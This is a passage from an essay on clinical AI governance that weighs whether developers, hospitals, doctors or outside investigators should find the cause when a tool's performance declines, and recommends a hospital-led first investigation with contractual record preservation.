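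### Who should investigate?

In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) calls the lack of clear responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI an "accountability vacuum". Laws exist, but organisations may not have decided who carries out each task. Agyei proposes a framework that includes incident investigation, and says the law doesn't yet impose every duty in it.

Developers have practical advantages in finding the cause. They can replay old versions, compare customers and repair a fault for everyone at once. They can also pool data that would be too sparse at a single hospital. Suppose the share of the tool's errors that users correct has fallen from 50% to 30%. Detecting this takes about 90 tool errors per period, or 900 reviewed cases if the tool is 90% accurate. A small hospital with 20 cases a week would need 45 weeks to collect them, while a developer with 20 such customers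 would need just over two. But pooling works only if the customers have the same problem. Developers also have a reason to blame users rather than the tool.

The hospital is better placed to notice a decline because it sees the final decisions and can interview staff, measure unaided performance and withhold advice in randomly chosen cases. It can also act immediately by changing a threshold or switching the tool off. The main objection to making hospitals find the cause is that many have no one who can analyse a model and no right to inspect it. A hospital also has its own reasons for blaming the software, especially if it would otherwise have to admit that it cut staff or training.

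Individual doctors are a poor choice for this duty. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the American Medical Association's argument that doctors shouldn't have to protect patients from a faulty tool when others control much of its design and deployment. The association wants developers, healthcare organisations and doctors each to answer for their own part. This position is unsurprising from a group that represents doctors, but a doctor who sees only her own cases would be unlikely to notice a gradual decline.

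An outside investigator has less reason to favour either side and could combine both sets of records. A 2026 EU regulation already provides a version of this by allowing the European Commission's AI Office to demand access to certain AI systems, order companies to retain data and appoint independent auditors. But these powers mainly cover systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and they exclude medical devices and tools for the administration of justice. They also don't extend to a hospital that only uses another company's system, so the AI Office couldn't use them to obtain the hospital's usage records.

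The main objection to outside investigators is that they arrive late. They can't recover a first judgement that nobody recorded or an old model that the developer has deleted. They are also too expensive to hire for every small decline.

It would probably work best for the hospital to lead the first investigation, with a contractual right to the developer's version history and to replays of old cases. An outside investigator could take over if the hospital and developer disagree or if patients have been seriously harmed. The contract would need to require both sides to preserve their records as soon as either reports a decline, because routine deletion could otherwise destroy evidence while they argue over who should investigate.
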